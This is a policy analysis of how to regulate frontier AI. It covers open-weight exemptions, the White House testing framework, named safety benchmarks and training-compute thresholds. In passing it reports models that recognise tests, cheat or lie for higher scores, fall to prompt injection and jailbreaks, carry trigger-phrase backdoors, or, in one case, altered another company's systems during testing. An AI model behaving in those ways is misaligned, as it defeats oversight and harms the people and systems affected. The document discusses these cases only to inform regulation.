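These interests don't make the arguments wrong, and companies with closed models have interests too, since expensive rules for open weights would burden their cheaper rivals. Two days before the letter appeared, more than 200 startups in the Little Tech Association warned the administration that restricting access to models from abroad could create a monopoly among the AI giants. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that domestic rules penalising open weights would privilege closed systems and cede leadership in open models to other countries. But the letter's 270 signatures are weaker evidence than the number suggests, because so many of the signatories sell chips, servers or software that open models make more valuable.

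In December, the Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, according to MLex's *Business Software Alliance calls for US AI law 'preemption with precision'*, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models. Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, reports that the group told them companies across industry benefit from open weights, including through lower AI costs. BSA's chief executive, Victoria Espinel, had already stated its principle in August, in BSA's *Supporting Choice in the AI Model Ecosystem* (2026): "Tie responsibility to conduct, not release." She wants the law to look at how an organisation deploys and governs a system, regardless of how it obtained the model. She also wants governments to publish guidance on how to check an open model's source and integrity.

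Espinel's principle works well for a bank that uses a downloaded model to decide loan applications. The bank chose the model and the task, it can test the two together, and the regulator can still reach it afterward. The principle works badly for the biological-weapon claim, because a person who downloads a model to help make a weapon won't file a governance plan. The developer may therefore be the last party in the chain that the law can require to prove anything. Publishing the weights is also something the developer does, so the principle needs a further reason why that act shouldn't count as conduct.

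In *Supporting Openness & Safety*, Derek Slater (2026) proposes a more careful test, under which open developers would not be exempt but legal duties would reflect an actor's "actual knowledge and control". His example is California's Digital Age Assurance Act of 2025, which requires operating-system providers to ask for a user's age during account setup and pass an age range to applications. Apple and Microsoft can do this, but a Linux distribution run by volunteers may not have user accounts. After open-source groups complained, legislators revised the definition of "provider" to exclude anyone who distributes an operating system or application under a licence that lets recipients copy, change and redistribute it. Colorado adopted a similar approach.

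Under Slater's test of actual knowledge and control, the law shouldn't require developers of open-weight models to monitor accounts, because after release they have almost no control and know only what users choose to tell them. Before release, developers control the training data, how hard their testers try, and whether to publish at all. The same criteria would therefore support a demanding duty to test before release, including tests on copies that the testers have retrained. Özcan and colleagues want much the same thing. The Manhattan Institute, which wants more American open-weight models, also accepts independent risk evaluation before release. It proposes protecting AI companies from antitrust claims when they cooperate on security, if they agree to publish capable models on a regular schedule once those models pass the evaluation.

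However, if the test reduces a developer's duties as its control shrinks, a company can shed some of those duties by choosing to publish its model's weights. California could tolerate this for age checks because other companies with accounts and infrastructure can still carry them out, but there may be no such company when someone runs a model on a private machine.

Another objection is that restricting open weights pushes people towards AI systems whose use nobody can check. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, makes this case in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026). Most countries can't train frontier models. He cites a count by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, who found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which had the processors that advanced AI needs. Open weights let countries that can't train frontier models run and adapt existing models locally. If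 richer countries restrict access without offering a supervised alternative, Gomes expects users to turn to informal channels, foreign cloud services and suppliers outside Western regulation.

His evidence for this displacement is mostly indirect. He points to a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips despite export controls, and to a Gartner survey in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. These examples show that people evade hardware export controls and workplace bans, but they don't show how many people would find a withheld model elsewhere, or whether the most dangerous users would be among them.

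Gomes also argues that limiting distribution doesn't address the technical problem, because users can fine-tune away the safeguards of some hosted models too. He would move much of the checking into hardware. Chips would keep signed records of large training runs and report their compliance at intervals, and the most capable models would run only as verified instances that nobody could copy without authorisation. Such models would no longer be open-weight in the usual sense. His proposal for them is close to the restricted tiers of *Beyond the Binary*, but with chips instead of a sandbox enforcing the restrictions. He also acknowledges that older chips without these features would remain in use for years.

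### Release as a business decision

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, objects to an exemption for open-weight models. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), he argues that developers should reduce a model's risks to an acceptable level, and that publishing the weights is a "separate business decision" that doesn't change that duty. He also calls banning open weights as a class a terrible idea.

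MacCarthy's best example is Meta's Muse Spark. Version 1.1, a closed model, reached the internet during cybersecurity testing because of a testing vendor's mistake, and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy sees no sense in requiring less testing of the new version just because more people will be able to run it. His argument is persuasive, since giving everyone a copy of a model doesn't reduce the risk that it breaks into other people's computers.

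The same reasoning counts against a special burden on open-weight developers, since a business choice shouldn't increase the duty either. But the same duty will require more work from some developers than others, because a developer that gives up monitoring and recall has to reduce the risk by other means or show that its model is less capable. As with Europe's single competition test for telecoms networks, the law could burden some developers more heavily without mentioning open weights.

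MacCarthy rejects the objection that testing safeguards on an open model is pointless because users can remove them, sometimes in minutes. He replies that people can also strip safeguards from closed models, by fine-tuning them or training a new model on their outputs, and that this is no reason to leave safeguards out. He is right that a removable safeguard still deters casual misuse. But a company that sells fine-tuning can inspect the training data and refuse the job, which the publisher of weights cannot do. For an open model, a reviewer therefore learns much less from a test with the safeguards in place and would also need results from a copy without them.

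The second objection is that nobody can enforce a ban on a published model. MacCarthy thinks a review must be backed by such a ban for models that fail. Most users get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on rented servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can reach all of these companies. Some people would still share a banned model covertly, but ordinary companies would avoid it. This argument probably holds for the largest models, which need expensive hardware. It is weaker for small ones because, as Gomes notes, free tools already let people run compressed models on consumer machines. A ban would also do little to stop a few determined people who had downloaded the weights before the model failed its review.

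### The White House testing framework

The American government had to choose between these positions in the summer of 2026, and did so mostly in private. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on AI's catastrophic risks. It called for a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before public release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). By July, some officials were suggesting export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models, in retaliation for Chinese companies' alleged use of American models' outputs to train their own. MacCarthy says these suggestions prompted the industry campaign for open weights.

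On 3 August the White House said it had finished the framework. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a test of the hacking abilities of advanced American models. The White House did not release the document, the metrics or a starting date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). Two days later, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the framework would not apply to open-weight models, citing three unnamed people familiar with the policy.

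Dahlkamp and colleagues noted that open models did not yet match the most advanced American ones. If that was the reason for the exemption, the government could instead have set a capability threshold, which would have excluded weaker models, open or closed, and covered an open model once it caught up. Because the gap was only about three months, the exemption would soon cover models as capable as those the government had decided to test. MacCarthy attributes the exemption partly to the campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association.

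On 13 August MacCarthy could still say only that open models were "apparently" excluded, because there was no public text to check. He also considered the scheme voluntary in name only, since a company that refused could face export controls or other intervention. As of 10 September the White House had still not published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The details of a hacking test should stay secret because developers could train their models to pass it, but that reason doesn't apply to the list of models the test covers. Open-weight developers need to know whether they are subject to a review before they can prepare evidence for it.

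The administration then turned to what Trump called "self-policing". On 29 September he and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists its four layers: internal controls during training and deployment, an internal team to check them, outside auditors, and a board committee to review the audits and enforce repairs. The accord has no formal enforcement and doesn't appear to apply to the rest of the industry. On 4 October Trump announced an interagency "Super Intelligence Force", whose report on AI's risks and opportunities is due after 120 days, around 1 February 2027.

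Officials met the signatories again on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January. CNA's account includes no separate terms for open weights, although two signatories, Meta and Nvidia, publish open-weight models. The promise to monitor models during deployment suits hosted models. When Meta publishes the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its auditor will be able to examine how Meta trained and tested the model, but not what most users do with it.

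Lawmakers can also sort models by where they come from, as the China FIREWALL Act does, rather than by how they are distributed. The Manhattan Institute cites independent tests that found Chinese open models far easier to manipulate than American ones, but a regulator can test for that directly in a model from any country. Origin is a better guide to faults that tests may miss, such as behaviour that a developer deliberately trained in and that only a secret phrase sets off. But origin is hard to define, because a company in Texas can download Chinese weights, retrain them and publish the result under its own name. MacCarthy would instead require any model sold in the United States to meet American safety requirements, which would cover Kimi without naming China and would also cover Amazon's and Meta's models.

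## The case for naming tests in the law

MacCarthy's proposal that every model sold in the United States meet American safety requirements works only if somebody writes those requirements down. Supporters of specific rules want Congress or a regulator to say which tests a developer must run and which results are good enough. Under a general duty to test, the imaginary company that hired testers for two days and gave them no tools could claim to have complied.

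Suppose a law tells chatbot makers to "take adequate steps to test for biological misuse", and a company tests for two days. A regulator who thinks that was too short has to find experts to say so, and the company will find experts who disagree. Now suppose the rule calls for 500 set prompts, 40 hours of attacks from each of ten qualified testers, and no more than five harmful answers (these numbers are invented). The company knows what to budget for, and the regulator can compare results across companies. If the testers stopped after 20 hours, their timesheets would prove the violation without a judge having to decide what "adequate" means.

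Written tests also give developers some protection against officials' use of undisclosed criteria, since a company can prepare for a published test, even a poor one. In June 2026 the Trump administration effectively restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, according to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The group, which wants binding federal rules, calls the result a de facto licensing scheme.

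ARI's main complaint, however, is that companies define safety for themselves. By its account, each of the three leading developers has retreated from or found a way around its own safety commitments within two years. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A company may have good reasons for such a change, but a limit it can lift on its own gives the public little assurance.

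### When rules work better than principles

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest treatment of this choice. A rule prescribes or forbids a particular behaviour, such as driving faster than 70 miles per hour. A principle states an aim, such as driving at a reasonable speed, and leaves drivers to work out what that means. Requirements can also fall between the two, on a scale from general to specific. "Frontier systems should be safe and secure" is a principle, "developers must test for dangerous capabilities before release" is a mild rule, and a rule that also names the test protocol is close to the specific end.

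They agree with much of the case for rules. Rules usually give companies more certainty and cost less to enforce, and an inspector can check compliance more easily. But whoever drafts a rule has to know what adequate behaviour looks like, and has to keep updating the rule as the technology changes. Companies may also treat a rule as a box to tick, or exploit it. Their example is Volkswagen, whose diesel cars ran software that recognised an emissions test and cleaned up the exhaust while the test lasted. (AI models can sometimes recognise tests too.)

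Schuett and colleagues suggest four questions for deciding how specific a requirement should be:

- How well do people understand the risk?
- Is it clear which behaviour would reduce it?
- How much does legal certainty matter?
- How closely do companies' incentives match the public interest?

They therefore favor keeping testing duties abstract for now, in statutes, regulations and even voluntary standards. Testing was still "more art than science" when they wrote. The best way to bring out a model's abilities differs from one model to the next, and the company's staff usually know most about it. They recommend starting with principles, having regulators and outside parties watch closely how companies apply them, and building government expertise quickly. The rules can become more specific as good practice settles.

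So they disagree with ARI more about timing than about the end goal. They also list three conditions that would favour a rules-heavy approach sooner: adequate safety measures exist and lawmakers can describe them, people outside the companies can improve those measures about as well as the companies can, and legal certainty is a central aim. In 2024 they thought these conditions did not hold.

The second and third conditions look more plausible now. Several outside groups build and run their own attacks on safeguards, and legal certainty is worth more to a developer whose release the government might stop without a published reason. The first is harder to judge. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the nonprofit safety research group FAR.AI, proposes a "Minimal Standard for Safeguards" made up entirely of defences that developers already run. That makes the standard feasible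 for hosted models, but those defences may not be adequate.

The fourth question, about incentives, doesn't settle the matter. If companies would rather spend less on safety than the public wants, they will interpret principles in their own favor and look for ways around rules. Schuett and colleagues admit that they don't know which problem is worse. Supporters of named tests can at least say that outsiders can rerun a published test and catch some attempts to game it.

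Regulation can also become less detailed over time. American nuclear regulators began with detailed rules and moved towards principles from the 1990s, because the rules were burdensome and had not prevented accidents such as Three Mile Island. Schuett and colleagues note a big difference from AI, which is that the nuclear regulators started out knowing more than the industry because the military had developed the technology. An AI regulator would be writing detailed rules without that advantage.

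Reporting rules are among those they would write immediately. Governments already know roughly what information they need, and companies have commercial reasons to withhold it. A law could therefore specify exactly what a developer must disclose about a test before anyone is ready to specify the test itself.

### A federal floor

In August 2026 ARI published a detailed plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. It would cover developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and that spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each would have to publish a safety framework, as SB 53 already requires in California. Unlike SB 53, the plan would have a federal regulator set binding minimum standards for the frameworks, and developers could advise on those standards but not write them.

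The statute itself would fix five areas of risk:

1. chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats;
2. offensive hacking;
3. automated AI research;
4. harmful manipulation, including large influence operations;
5. autonomy, which covers misalignment and loss of control.

For each area, a developer would have to explain in its framework how it tests for the risk and why those tests are sufficient. It would also have to give the thresholds, expressed as model behaviour or test results, at which it must act, and say when it would notify the government. The regulator could add areas but not remove them.

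ARI's plan gives a regulator the power to name tests, rather than naming any itself, and sets a fixed cycle for reviewing the standards. The regulator isn't limited to what the industry already does. If one developer shows that a stronger safeguard is feasible, the regulator can require it of everyone in the next cycle. The plan also separates two judgements that a general duty tends to merge: whether a company does what its framework promises (compliance assurance) and whether those promises meet the federal standard (adequacy assurance). ARI would eventually let accredited private verifiers help with compliance assurance, but only the government could decide adequacy.

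A company that fully complied with a weak framework would pass the first examination, which tests compliance, but fail the second, which tests whether the framework itself is adequate. SB 53 has no equivalent of the second examination.

ARI also wants each cycle to protect the public at least as well as the previous one, even if better science justifies relaxing a technical requirement. This rule would stop a regulator from quietly weakening standards under pressure. It could be hard to apply when a test changes, though, because scores on the old and new versions have no common scale. If auditors threw out a third of a test's questions as faulty and the regulator then lowered the pass mark, lawyers could argue for years about whether the public was less protected.

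The plan covers only the largest developers, so it would not apply to the university group with its protein model. This narrow scope makes specific tests easier to write, since the covered systems are broadly alike. A law has to distinguish more between kinds of systems as it comes closer to naming tests.

### What a named test has to fix

A rule that names a test has to settle at least five things, not just give the test's title, because a different choice on any of them can turn a pass into a failure.

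| Item | What the rule has to settle | How a different choice could change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Task set | Which requests or problems, in which languages, and who may see them beforehand | A model that refuses blunt requests may answer disguised ones |
| Elicitation effort | How many attempts, by whom, with what tools and software | Testers who try for longer usually find more |
| Access | Whether testers use the public service, the model without its filters, or the weights | A filter can block an answer that the model itself would have given |
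| Scoring | Who or what judges an answer, and against which rubric | A lenient judge counts a partly useful recipe as safe |
| Pass mark | A failure rate, a cost to the attacker, or a comparison with other models | The same result passes one standard and fails another |

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle environments that people can solve without special training, can depend heavily on the software used to run the test. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test and manages what it can remember. It scored 99.9% on a harness that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. If a law had required extra safeguards for any model scoring above 80%, the requirement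 would have applied to GPT-6 Astra only when it was tested on the second harness.

Both scores are valid. The standard harness is better for comparing companies because every model gets the same software. For a dangerous ability, however, a regulator would want the higher score, since an attacker will use whatever software works best. A named test with a common harness therefore makes scores comparable but underestimates some models. This is a concrete version of Schuett and colleagues' point about elicitation, which is probably their best argument against naming tests. A rule could address this by requiring both runs, one on the common harness and one with the developer's best effort, at about twice the cost.

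Safeguard tests have the same problem, and different versions of a test sometimes share a name. HarmBench tests whether a model refuses harmful requests. Its original version applies 16 attack methods to each request and uses a specific model as the judge. The results in Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* come from a version that puts the 400 requests to the model directly and uses a different judge. A statute that required "a 95% refusal rate on HarmBench" would let a developer choose the version without attacks, which is presumably easier to pass.

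Companies often don't publish enough for a reader to notice such choices. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a model "refuses 94% of harmful prompts on HarmBench". To check it, an outsider would need the prompts, the judging procedure, the scoring rubric and the exact version of the model. The paper finds that safety claims are usually less reproducible than claims about ability, although more depends on them. It also cites Chouldechova and others, who found that differences between reported attack success rates often come from how people measured them rather than from the quality of the attacks.

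Pass marks even differ in type. FAR.AI estimates what an attacker would have to spend to find a "universal jailbreak", which it defines as a reusable attack that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area. An attack that worked on 70% wouldn't count, although it would be very useful to a criminal. In its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, the industry consortium MLCommons generally grades systems against a reference built from two small open-weight models that do well on the test. If MLCommons updated the reference, a company's grade could fall while its product stayed the same. Neither choice is unreasonable, but a legislature would have to make such a choice and defend it.

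### How quickly tests have aged

Even a fully specified test may not stay useful for long. Epoch AI, a research organisation, launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its hardest set of mathematics problems, in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5% of the 50 problems. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%, and it later solved the one problem that no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Epoch declared the tier saturated 14 months after its launch. That is less time than the roughly 16 months California originally gave its agency just to write the criteria for auditors under SB 813.

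The 5% and 97.6% scores come from different versions of the problem set. Epoch published a corrected version with 43 problems in June 2026, and according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The rise is far too large for the corrections to explain, but some earlier scores would probably have been different on the corrected set.

SWE-bench Verified asks models to repair real software and then runs checks on the repairs. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit and said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the set, and found that at least 59.4% of them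 had checks that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI later withdrew its support for SWE-bench Pro too, after an audit found faulty tasks.

If 138 problems make up 27.6% of the set, the set has 500 problems, and at least 82 of them (16.4%) had faulty checks. A programmer who solved every problem correctly, but whose solutions those checks rejected, would score below 84%. If the law set the pass mark at 85%, that programmer would fail, and a model that had memorised the accepted answers could pass.

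People often say that all such tests are "out of date", but they failed for three different reasons.

- Saturation means that the leading models score near the top, so the test no longer separates them.
- Contamination means that a model has met the questions or answers in training, so its score partly measures memory.
- Defects are errors in the questions or the marking. They can be there from the first day, and nobody may notice until models become good enough for the errors to matter.

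Saturation is less of a problem for a legal minimum than for a ranking. A regulator who requires cars to have working brakes would be pleased if every car passed. Saturation on a test of dangerous ability is also useful to a regulator, because it means developers can no longer cite that test to argue that their models are unable to cause harm. A minimum that everyone meets becomes misleading only when real attackers have moved on to something harder. Contamination and defects are more serious because they make the score wrong, whatever the law uses it for.

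FrontierMath and SWE-bench measure ability. There is much less evidence on how safeguard tests age, and none of it seems to be as well dated as the FrontierMath record. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point writes that there are hundreds of public benchmarks for what models can do, but "almost nothing systematic" on whether they are safe and secure to use. Stanford AIMS marks its version of HarmBench as saturated, along with *SimpleSafetyTests*, which uses blunt requests about severe harms, and *XSTest*, which also checks whether models refuse harmless requests that only sound dangerous. It doesn't say when they became saturated.

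These results probably reflect the tests more than the models. Researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) chose SimpleSafetyTests for *HELM Safety* (2024) as a rough lower bound, covering requests that anyone would recognise as harmful. AIMS's data for *Anthropic Red Team*, also marked saturated, reuse old conversations between human attackers and a chatbot as a fixed list of prompts, which can't adapt as a person would when a model refuses. In July 2026 FAR.AI generated attacks automatically and tried several hundred thousand prompts on four leading models. Two withstood the attacks, and the safeguards of the other two were broken at little cost. Under a law that had named the saturated tests, all four might have been approved.

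### One yardstick for open and proprietary models

On 1 December 2026 Nvidia released Model Risk Bench, a set of tools for finding and reducing risks in AI models. Nvidia developed the tools with Microsoft and other members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group it introduced in July. Infosecurity Magazine reports that they combine tests, shared definitions of risk, and further training aimed at the weaknesses found in testing. Contributors include Cisco, Scale AI and Hugging Face, which Nvidia is expected to buy.

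The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis also uses Nvidia and Microsoft's classification of risks in a public ranking of open-weight and proprietary models, which it launched the same day. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes a Safety Index that combines four public tests with one of the company's own, which checks whether refusals hold up against common adversarial techniques. The index also gives credit for answering harmless requests, so a model can't get a perfect score by refusing everything.

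This is the closest thing so far to a common safeguard test for both kinds of model, and a regulator could adopt something like it fairly quickly. Asking every model the same questions would show a buyer how each behaves as supplied. For an open-weight model, though, a regulator would also need results from a copy with its refusals removed.

Nvidia and Microsoft have a stake in the answer, as they did when they signed July's open letter on open weights. Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance has asked regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities", according to Engadget's *NVIDIA launches 'Open Secure AI Alliance' initiative to improve cyber defense*. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had not joined at the launch, according to Infosecurity Magazine's July article *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*. Nvidia is also a launch partner for the separate Cyber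 Index that Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced in September. This doesn't prove bias, and Artificial Analysis runs the index itself. But whoever defines the risks influences which failures count, so a legislature that wrote the Cyber Index into law would partly be adopting the choices of companies it regulates.

Supplying the tests and the corrective training together creates another problem. A developer can usefully find a weakness, train it away and measure the improvement. But if a regulator then judged the model by the same tests, its score could rise faster than its safety improved. The regulator would need questions the developer had never seen.

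A second project suggests that tests developed with an interested company don't always favor its products. The security company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December with 17 benchmarks, including 12 new ones developed with Nvidia. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst on prompt injection, where attackers hide instructions in material that an agent reads. Attackers compromised it 94.3% of the time, compared with 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon within 15 attacks. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations independently and controls the findings.

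The tracker's results also make it harder to choose a single test. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was the least likely to cheat for a higher score, at 0.8%, but Google's models were best at resisting hidden instructions. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* concludes that performance can vary a great deal with the type of test. A law would need to name several tests and specify whether a model may make up for failing one by doing well on another.

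### Crash tests and drug trials

Supporters of named tests can accept almost all of this and reply that other industries tolerate it. In the United States, carmakers can design a car as they like, but the government chooses the crash test. The federal standard for protecting people in a frontal crash specifies the barrier, the speed and the dummies, and it limits the forces that instruments in a dummy may record. Schuett and colleagues count crash testing as an example of regulation by principle, in which carmakers meet broad safety objectives without following set procedures, but the American rules don't fit that description well.

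Regulators have revised that test repeatedly. For years it relied on a dummy the size of an average man, so a car could pass and still be dangerous for many of its passengers. After air bags killed children and small adults in the 1990s, regulators kept the requirement but added dummies representing small women and children in 2000.

Drug law is less prescriptive. Since 1962 American companies have had to show that a new drug works through "adequate and well-controlled investigations", but each company proposes its own trial, and the regulator can object to the design before the trial starts. In 1997 Congress allowed approval on one good trial with supporting evidence in suitable cases. An AI law on this model would name the kind of study and have the developer commit to the details beforehand, which would rule out the two-day test without requiring every company to use the same prompts.

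An AI regulator would have to revise its tests far more often than a car regulator does, because people who attack AI models keep learning, while the human skull is as fragile as it was in 1970. But even a test that needs replacing every year gives developers a definite standard to meet and courts a definite standard to enforce in the meantime.

Carmakers have also objected to unclear tests. In 1972 a federal appeals court agreed with Chrysler and others that the government had specified its crash dummy so loosely that a car might pass with one dummy and fail with another. The government published a detailed specification for a better dummy the following year.

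## The case for regulating companies or uses instead of models

A law that requires tests for AI models has to define which models it covers, and lawmakers have mostly done this by the number of computing operations used in training. Some critics think such definitions will keep going out of date as the technology changes. They would instead apply the requirements to large companies or to uses such as medical diagnosis, which legislators already know how to identify.

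### Covering large developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue for regulating companies. Under their sample wording, a law would apply to anyone who spent more than an illustrative $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. They expect a company-based test to need less updating than a model-based one, because the leading companies change more slowly than their products.

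Ball and Ramakrishnan's main objection to compute thresholds is that training compute has become a worse guide to what a model can do. In September 2024, the month SB 1047 was vetoed, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and o1-mini, a much smaller version that beat many leading models at mathematics and coding. They think o1-mini would almost certainly have fallen below SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Models like these also do better with more computing time per question, which a count of training operations doesn't include.

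The count of training operations is hard to define. Suppose a developer's final training run uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations, an earlier attempt that crashed used 1 × 10²⁵, and another model used 2 × 10²⁵ to write practice problems for the new one. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ if everything counts, which puts the model over a 10²⁶ threshold, but the model is under the threshold if only the final run counts. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that companies will game the answers to questions about what counts and that states will choose different answers, though they don't say the questions are unanswerable.

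A law covering any model that shows dangerous abilities would avoid proxies but worsen the problem Coglianese and Lazer described, of firms that prefer not to look for risks. A single finding would bring the developer under the whole law.

A law that regulates whole companies can also address risks that no test of a model would reveal, such as a spy stealing a training method or managers quietly abolishing an internal safety check. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, which American law often regulates as institutions because a failure in a bank's processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. Drug law regulates individual products, since a pill rarely becomes more dangerous because of something the company does after the pill leaves the factory.

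The comparison suits hosted models better than open-weight ones, whose published copies are more like the pill.

Regulating companies instead of models would simplify reporting. A law about models has to define when a changed model counts as a new one, which is awkward when developers constantly retrain and recombine their systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have a company report at regular intervals on major new capabilities in any of its systems, and again when it makes a decision likely to add a lot of capability or risk.

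However, the trigger only determines who has to prove something. If the law then requires evidence mostly about procedures, it will have the same weakness as SB 813's audits. Ball and Ramakrishnan's scheme allows requirements about particular models, and an assurance requirement would need them.

### Covering uses

In *AI safety is not a model property* (AI Snake Oil, 2024), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made an influential argument for looking at uses. They say that asking whether a model is safe makes no sense without specifying a context. One of their examples is a phishing email, which may be an ordinary message about a deadline with a link to a harmful page that the model never sees. To refuse all such requests, a model would have to refuse to write ordinary emails. An email provider can inspect the link, so it has a better chance of stopping the attack.

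Engineers in older fields already assess safety by use. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes how safety engineers assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather, which the paper calls downstream safety. Work on frontier models is mostly upstream, such as testing whether a model can evade human control or explain how to make a bomb. A use-based law would require downstream evidence. A hospital would have to show that its diagnostic system works for its patients, whichever model it uses, and nobody would need to define a frontier model. The EU's AI Act was originally designed around uses and still lists high-risk ones, although the EU has postponed the duties attached to them.

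Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that use-based laws impose as small a burden as they seem to. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments wherever AI could materially affect someone's access to jobs, loans or other services. As they read it, a small business that advertised a job on social media might have had to write both documents, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the ad. They also point out that users can't detect or fix every fault. If training has left a model with a tendency to deceive people, it might also deceive the hospital that buys it.

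*AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some protections belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it. For example, an email provider can block a phishing link, but it can't remove hazardous biology information from a model's training data.

### What the thresholds stand in for

The laws now in force mix these approaches. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide from the evaluation group METR, summarises the main triggers. The EU applies its safety requirements to any frontier company that has used at least 10²⁵ operations to train a model deployed there, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. California's SB 53 has a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Its heavier duties, including publishing a framework, apply only if the developer also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the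 previous calendar year. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 therefore identifies companies by their models and regulates some of their wider conduct, such as how they secure model weights. Ball and Ramakrishnan had described this kind of hybrid as a possible step towards a fully company-based law.

| Trigger | What it stands in for | Whom it can miss |
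|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations (EU) | Abilities that could cause harm on a large scale | Developers of small but capable models, or of narrow scientific ones |
| 10²⁶ operations (California) | A place at the technical frontier | The same developers, and those whose models fall between the two thresholds |
| Revenue above $500 million (California's heavier duties) | Ability to pay for compliance | Well-funded startups with few sales |
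| Research spending above $1 billion (Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample) | A place among the leading developers | Developers who build cheaply on others' work |
| A listed use | The harm a failure could do in that setting | People who hide what they are doing, and uses nobody listed |

Revenue is probably the oddest of these proxies. A startup with $3 billion from investors and no revenue could train one of the world's strongest models. California would require it to report serious incidents but not to publish a framework. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would cover it once it planned to spend enough.

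#### A biological design model

Evo 2 is a genome model that the Arc Institute, a nonprofit, released with open weights in 2025. Its largest version has about 40 billion parameters, and the institute trained it on roughly 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code. A common rule of thumb multiplies the parameters by the amount of training data and then by six:

6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations.

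By that estimate, Evo 2 used less than a quarter of the EU's threshold and about 2% of California's. Lowering the thresholds might not help, because the EU defines a general-purpose model as one that has "significant generality" and can do a wide range of tasks. A $1 billion spending test would also miss the university group from the earlier examples.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI would have covered Evo 2. It set a separate reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and Evo 2's training used about 20 times that many. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Crossing the threshold would have meant that the government should be told about Evo 2, not that the model was dangerous. Like the EU's provisions on general-purpose models, the rule covered more because it named a technology.

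#### A small firm with strong open weights

A firm with 40 employees and $30 million in revenue might publish a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The EU's threshold would cover the model if it were deployed in the EU, but California's SB 53 would not apply. If the firm had used 10²⁶ operations, SB 53 would require incident reports but not a framework, because the firm's revenue would be too low. A modified copy of its model could still do as much harm as one from a rich company.

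Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge this gap. They think company-based rules would still be necessary, but might not be adequate, if models well behind the frontier became able to help many people build weapons. They admit they have no very good answer to this, but suggest spending heavily to make critical infrastructure more resilient.

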